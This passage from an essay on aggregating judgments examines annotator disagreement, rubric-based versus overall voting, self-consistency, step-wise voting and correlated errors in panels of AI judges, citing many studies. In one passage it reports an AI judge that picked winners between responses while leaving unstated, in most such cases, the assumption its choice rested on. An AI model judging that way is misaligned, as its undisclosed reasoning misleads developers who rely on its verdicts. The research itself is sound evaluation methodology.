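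Agreement between annotators is often modest. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting cases in which all the preferences were slight. Agreement on rating scales is also modest. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined six sets of human ratings of essays, dialogues and long answers. Raters gave the level nearest the other raters' average between 51% and 73% of the time, depending on the set.

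For the jury theorem, the cause of the disagreement matters more than the amount. Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested comparisons and judged that matters of taste or unclear prompts, rather than annotators' mistakes, influenced over 75% of the disagreements. In one comparison, the prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Neither length is an error. Differences over length contributed to 38% of the contested MultiPref cases and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. These causes are the researchers' own interpretation, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of about 0.59).

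Some apparent differences in taste are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Suppose each answer matches a stable preference with probability p, independently on the two occasions. Ignoring ties, the two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. On that estimate, about one label in five doesn't match the annotator's own preference.

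*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels reflect no preference, because people answer just to complete the task. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. But consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on, yet each could answer with perfect consistency.

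Reliability weights can't easily correct disagreement even among experts judging professional work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed doctors' judgments of AI responses to health questions and found that 81.8% of the variation in disagreement lay in the individual cases. The identity of the physician explained little, so giving some physicians more weight would probably gain little. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, but no higher when the medicine itself was ambiguous.

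### Rubrics as premises

A rubric, a list of separate criteria for judging an output, can remove some of the ambiguity in a word like "helpful". It also lets the developer choose between the premise-based procedure, in which raters vote on each criterion, and the conclusion-based procedure, in which they vote only on whether the output is acceptable.

Suppose that an answer to a medical question is acceptable if and only if it meets six criteria, such as giving the correct dose and mentioning a dangerous drug interaction. Five annotators each judge every criterion correctly with probability 0.9, and all their errors are independent. A majority is right about one criterion with probability

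0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991.

A good response passes all six votes with probability 0.991⁶, or about 0.95. But a single annotator accepts it on all six criteria with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so if the five annotators vote on the overall verdict, a majority approves it only about 56% of the time.

| | Votes on criteria | Vote on overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good response passes | 95% | 56% |
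| Response failing one criterion is rejected | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The overall vote is only slightly better than voting on the criteria at catching a flawed response, because an annotator's errors can cancel out. If every response either meets all six criteria or fails exactly one, voting on the criteria gives more correct labels unless fewer than about 1.6% of responses meet all six.

Adding annotators improves the overall vote only slowly, because a competence of 0.9 is barely above List's threshold for six premises, about 0.89. Even 101 annotators would approve the good response only about 74% of the time. With five annotators of competence 0.85, the good response would pass 85% of the time if they voted on each criterion, but only 28% of the time if they voted on the response overall.

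These figures assume that errors are independent. But annotators are prone to halo effects, in which a general impression of a response influences their marks on every criterion. In the extreme case, each annotator is right about all six criteria or wrong about all six, and both procedures pass the good response 99.1% of the time.

Annotators may also share a bias on one criterion. If nearly all of them mistake a plain style for a lack of detail in a fifth of good responses, voting on the criteria will pass at most about 80% of good responses, however many annotators vote. Agreement among the annotators would not reveal this bias. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI model rewrite the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most. For news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human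 experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

### Criteria that trade off

In practice, criteria are rarely all essential. A response may be more thorough but harder to read, and many rubrics don't specify which matters more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two travel options and mentions the cost, which meets the first two of four criteria. The other picks a single option in at most twelve words, which meets the last two. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin. The annotators could agree on which criteria each answer meets and the group would still have no verdict, because it has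 no connection rule.

An overall vote produces a verdict only because each annotator privately supplies a rule for weighing the criteria. AI judges do this too. Pan and colleagues found that when criteria conflicted and the trade-off between them was unspecified, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments. In 119 of those, it did not state the assumption its choice depended on.

People seem to agree at least that a response is better overall if it is better on one or more criteria and worse on none. Pan and colleagues applied this rule to MultiPref raters' scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Across 2,707 judgments, the result contradicted the rater's own overall preference only 0.6% of the time. When they replaced the rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. The raters thus appear to disagree mostly about the premises,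 as the judges do in the discursive dilemma. However, a halo effect could produce the same pattern, because raters who already prefer a response may score it higher on every criterion.

Many developers avoid yes-or-no votes altogether and add up weighted scores. The order of pooling then makes no difference. Let sᵢₖ be annotator i's score on criterion k, and wₖ the criterion's weight. Averaging over n annotators and then adding up the criteria gives the same total as adding first and averaging afterwards:

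Σₖ wₖ(Σᵢ sᵢₖ/n) = (Σᵢ Σₖ wₖsᵢₖ)/n.

In the breach-of-contract case, for example, the judges' average scores for the two premises are both 2/3, which add to 4/3. Their individual totals are 2, 1 and 1, which also average 4/3. The order of the steps matters again if annotators use different weights, or if the developer takes a majority or applies a pass mark before the last step.

### Studies of criteria and whole responses

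The largest difference in favour of whole-response judgments comes from legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons between whole responses. Rankings from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rankings from the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgments, where comparisons favoured the better response 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%.

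This result does not show that voting on conclusions beats voting on premises. The lawyers compared two responses in one format and scored a single response in the other, and people often find comparing easier than scoring. The rubrics also added and subtracted points rather than requiring every premise in a fixed set to hold. But the result may well reflect a weakness of rubrics, which can omit qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but struggle to list. Similarly, the experts in List's shuttle example sensed a fault but could not locate it.

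Other evidence favours separate criteria. Coyne cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which labels for separate aspects of a response were more useful for training than overall labels. Han and Kim describe a study in which Chen and colleagues brought the results closer to the human labels by discarding JudgmentBench criteria on which AI judges disagreed. We would expect this from List's analysis if the judges could not assess the discarded criteria reliably.

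Rao and Callison-Burch had AI judges read a rubric either one criterion at a time or all at once, using nine human-labelled datasets. Their main conclusions were the same in both cases, including that the judges tended to make the same errors. But the judges gave a separate verdict on every criterion in both setups, so this comparison did not test different ways of pooling their votes.

None of these studies directly compares the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Such a comparison would need responses whose correct verdict is known, an agreed connection rule, and annotators' judgments of both the individual criteria and the response as a whole. The two kinds of judgment should come from separate sessions, or from separate groups of equally skilled annotators, to limit halo effects.

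## Majority votes among AI models

A language model generates text partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. In a method called self-consistency, developers sample several answers from one model and keep the most frequent one. They also take votes among different models, including judge panels that vote on whether an output is correct or which of two outputs is better. Nearly all of these votes are on conclusions rather than on the reasons for them.

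### Counting final answers

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. For a maths problem, the model writes out a solution several times, and a program extracts the final answers and selects the most common one. The reasoning doesn't affect the vote, so an answer reached through two mistakes that cancel out counts as much as one with a valid derivation.

List's results on the conclusion-based procedure assume a yes-or-no conclusion, but the vote can work much better when many answers are possible. Suppose a problem has ten steps, the model gets each right with probability 0.9, and any mistake leads to a wrong final answer. As with the ten premises earlier, only about 35% of samples are right, which would lose a yes-or-no vote. But the other 65% may be split among many different answers. If each step has one likely mistake, about 4% of samples (0.1 × 0.9⁹) make that mistake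 and no other, so the right answer leads its closest rival by nine to one. List and Goodin proved that if independent voters are more likely to choose the right option than any other single option, the most popular option in a large enough group is almost certainly right.

By the same reasoning, self-consistency lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right and a 50% chance of making one particular mistake, the most frequent answer among 100 samples is right only about 14% of the time.

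*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open-weight models on five maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Going from 2 samples to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On school maths problems, a single sample was right 34% of the time and at least one of 30 was right 54% of the time, but voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, which probably made the samples more alike. Two models reasoned first anyway, and they gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 samples.

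### Voting on each step

The premise-based alternative is to vote on the steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

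Each call gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return only the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then started the next step from the winning position. Unlike a judge in the breach-of-contract case, a voter therefore never builds on its own earlier mistakes. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

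Let p be the chance that one sample gets a step right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong samples agree. If the required margin is k, the right answer wins the step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). This is the formula for reading a split vote, with k as the margin. For all s steps to be right, the probability is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Suppose p = 0.998. Without voting, the chance of completing the puzzle is effectively zero. With a margin of two, the chance of an error at each step is about ((1 − p)/p)², or 0.000004. About four errors are then expected in a million steps, so the chance of a perfect run is only 1.5%. With a margin of three, that chance rises to 99.2%. The required margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

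Voting on whole solutions would cost too much. On the same assumptions, a whole solution is right with probability pˢ, and its closest rival, which contains one particular mistake, has probability (1 − p)pˢ⁻¹. The ratio of these probabilities is p/(1 − p), the same as for a single step, so the right solution would win if it ever appeared. But with p = 0.998, it would appear about once in 10⁹¹² attempts. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, for a 95% chance of success, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost about five times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 10,000 would cost hundreds of millions of times as much.

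The method only works if someone can divide the task into steps that the model usually gets right. In this case the prompt included the strategy, and a short program could have solved the puzzle. Many tasks have no known list of steps, and finding one may be the hardest part.

It also assumes that the model rarely repeats an error on the same step. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times. But when they kept responses that were very long or badly formatted, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding those responses removed some of the repeated errors, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong move were the model's most likely answer at even one of the million steps, requiring a larger margin would make failure more likely.

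### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli tested whether different models make different mistakes by having nine judges from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and their most common label counted as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best judge. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates on easy, medium and hard items would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

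People can also share errors, but apparently less than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison probably favors the humans, because it draws labels at random from the pool for each item, as if annotators were interchangeable, and uses the same pool to determine the correct answer.

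Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. When the same judges had to choose the better of two responses, a task closer to reward modelling, they were worth 1.99 votes. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the two models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

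Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how far shared errors limit even an infinitely large panel. They assume that each AI model has a hidden score on each case and is right when the score is below a cutoff. The score is

√ρ* × W + √(1 − ρ*) × ε,

where W is a factor common to all the models, such as how misleading the case is, and ε is a model's own noise. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between two models' scores is ρ*, which is different from ρ, the correlation between their errors. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a cutoff of Φ⁻¹(p) makes each model right with probability p.

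In a very large panel, about half the models have noise below zero. The majority is therefore right whenever √ρ* × W is below the cutoff, and wrong whenever it is above. The chance that it is above is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ*).

For p = 0.8 and ρ* = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and √0.6 is 0.775, so a panel with an unlimited number of models errs with probability Φ(−1.087), or about 14%. A single model errs 20% of the time, so the panel removes less than a third of the errors. With these values, the correlation between the errors themselves is about 0.37, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured.

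Li and Hai estimated ρ* from 174,384 votes by 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, checking maths solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. For open-weight models from different families, ρ* averaged about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't. For repeated samples from the same model, the median ρ* was 1.00, and taking a majority vote of three samples barely reduced errors.

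Accuracy levels off because some cases mislead most voters, as in the earlier example of trials with misleading evidence. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a panel grows, its chance of error approaches the probability that a shared cause pushes the voters' competence below one half. If shared causes only move competence between, say, 0.6 and 0.9, the panel's accuracy still approaches 100% as it grows, though perhaps slowly.

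On a benchmark of Colombian law, the models' errors had shared causes and their accuracy varied widely. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority scored 84.3%, almost ten points above the average model but below four of the 15. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling issued after the models' training, so the models all lacked the same information. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

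The table compares several panels with their best members. The last row is for the best five-model team that Fortuna and Bertalanič found.

| Panel | Task | Majority | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 judges | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| | Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| | Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 95.5% |
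| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, 5 models | Maths, science and general knowledge | 83.2% | 86.8% |

A developer can identify the best model in an ensemble only by testing the models on questions with known answers. Without such a test, a majority vote may still be better than a model picked at random.

### When a majority does better

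Some panels do outperform all their members. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) used three classifiers to tell officials from members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. All three used the same model but received different inputs. Their majority vote classified 87.7% of speakers correctly, more than any of the three alone. Different information can evidently make up for a shared model, much as jurors who heard different witnesses would share fewer errors.

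The most favourable evidence for panels comes from problems with many possible answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers each solve a problem once. The panel then chose among twelve solutions by one of them, Qwen3-235B, favouring the final answer most members had reached. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it chose a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for self-consistency. On 674 olympiad problems, the figures were 72.6% and 65.4%.

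Part of this advantage may come from the strength of the other three models. Liu therefore also compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of those models. The mixed panels did better by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 AIME, a difference of only four or five problems. On the 2025 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

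Liu also compared the panel with four trained verifiers. Two were process reward models, which score each step of a solution and so judge something like its premises, while the panel compared only final answers. On 500 maths problems, the panel chose correctly 96.6% of the time and the verifiers 92.8% to 95.6%, though the panel's lead over the best verifier was not statistically significant. On the science questions, the panel scored 35.9% and the verifiers 26.8% to 32.3%. Each verifier was a single model and no group voted on the steps, so the results don't show that voting on conclusions is better than voting on premises. A fairer test would have several models vote on each step.

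The level of correlation can't explain why this panel did well and Kohli's did not, because errors were more correlated among Liu's models (0.47 on average) than among Kohli's judges (0.39). Correlation here measures only how often two models are wrong together, not whether they give the same wrong answer. Two judges who can only approve or reject must agree when both are wrong, but models that are wrong on a competition maths problem usually give different answers. On the 60 AIME problems, Liu's four models never all gave the same wrong answer. All four did so on 3% of the science questions and on 14% of the questions in a general-knowledge test with ten options each.

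The members' relative strength matters too. Liu acknowledges that the panel does not beat its strongest member when the models are very unequal. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a voter with competence p is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is 2.20 for a competence of 0.9 and 0.41 for a competence of 0.6, so one vote from the stronger voter should outweigh five from voters like the weaker one. Equally strong models also gain little from voting if they make few separate errors for the others to correct. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed three-member panels from five of the best small judges they tested, and the panels gained only 0.06% when accuracy was already near 89%.

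Combining models can also improve numerical estimates. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged rough estimates of quantities from five small models, the average error was 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best member. One model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, unlike two wrong votes for the same option, which add up.

### Weights and thresholds

Weighting the votes recovers little of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2% on the main set of sentence pairs. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates reliability from agreement, lowered accuracy there to 70.7%, probably because it counted agreement on shared errors as evidence of reliability. Across all four tasks, the best consistent result closed about 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy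 and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent.

Choosing models that differ from one another may help more. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if all models are equally accurate and equally correlated, no way of combining their votes can bring the error below the limit that Li and Hai derive for majorities. When models differ, Turkmen and colleagues recommend adding the one that provides the most information about the answer beyond what the models already chosen provide. On three datasets, panels chosen this way did better than same-sized panels of the most accurate models.

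Changing the number of votes needed for approval can also reduce the harm from errors, especially when accepting a bad output is worse than rejecting a good one. Li and Hai calculated each panel's loss as its false rejection rate plus its false acceptance rate multiplied by a weight, which ranged from a quarter to four. They chose thresholds on half the items and tested them on the other half. Simple majorities had an average scaled loss of 60.25. Thresholds that accounted for the weight but assumed independent errors reduced it to 52.50, and also accounting for correlations between errors reduced it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the threshold to the weight.

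However, a stricter threshold is not always safer. If models are more likely to err together on bad outputs than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by a large majority with some dissent. In Kohli's main test, unanimous panels were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would have been expected from nine independent judges.

The reliability of a unanimous answer depends on the subject. Liu's four models all agreed on 85% of the 500 maths problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. When they all agreed on a science question, they were right only 77% of the time. A developer could accept the unanimous maths answers and send the rest for further checking. If the developer did the same with the science questions, nearly a quarter of the accepted answers would be wrong, and another vote among the same models probably wouldn't catch the errors.
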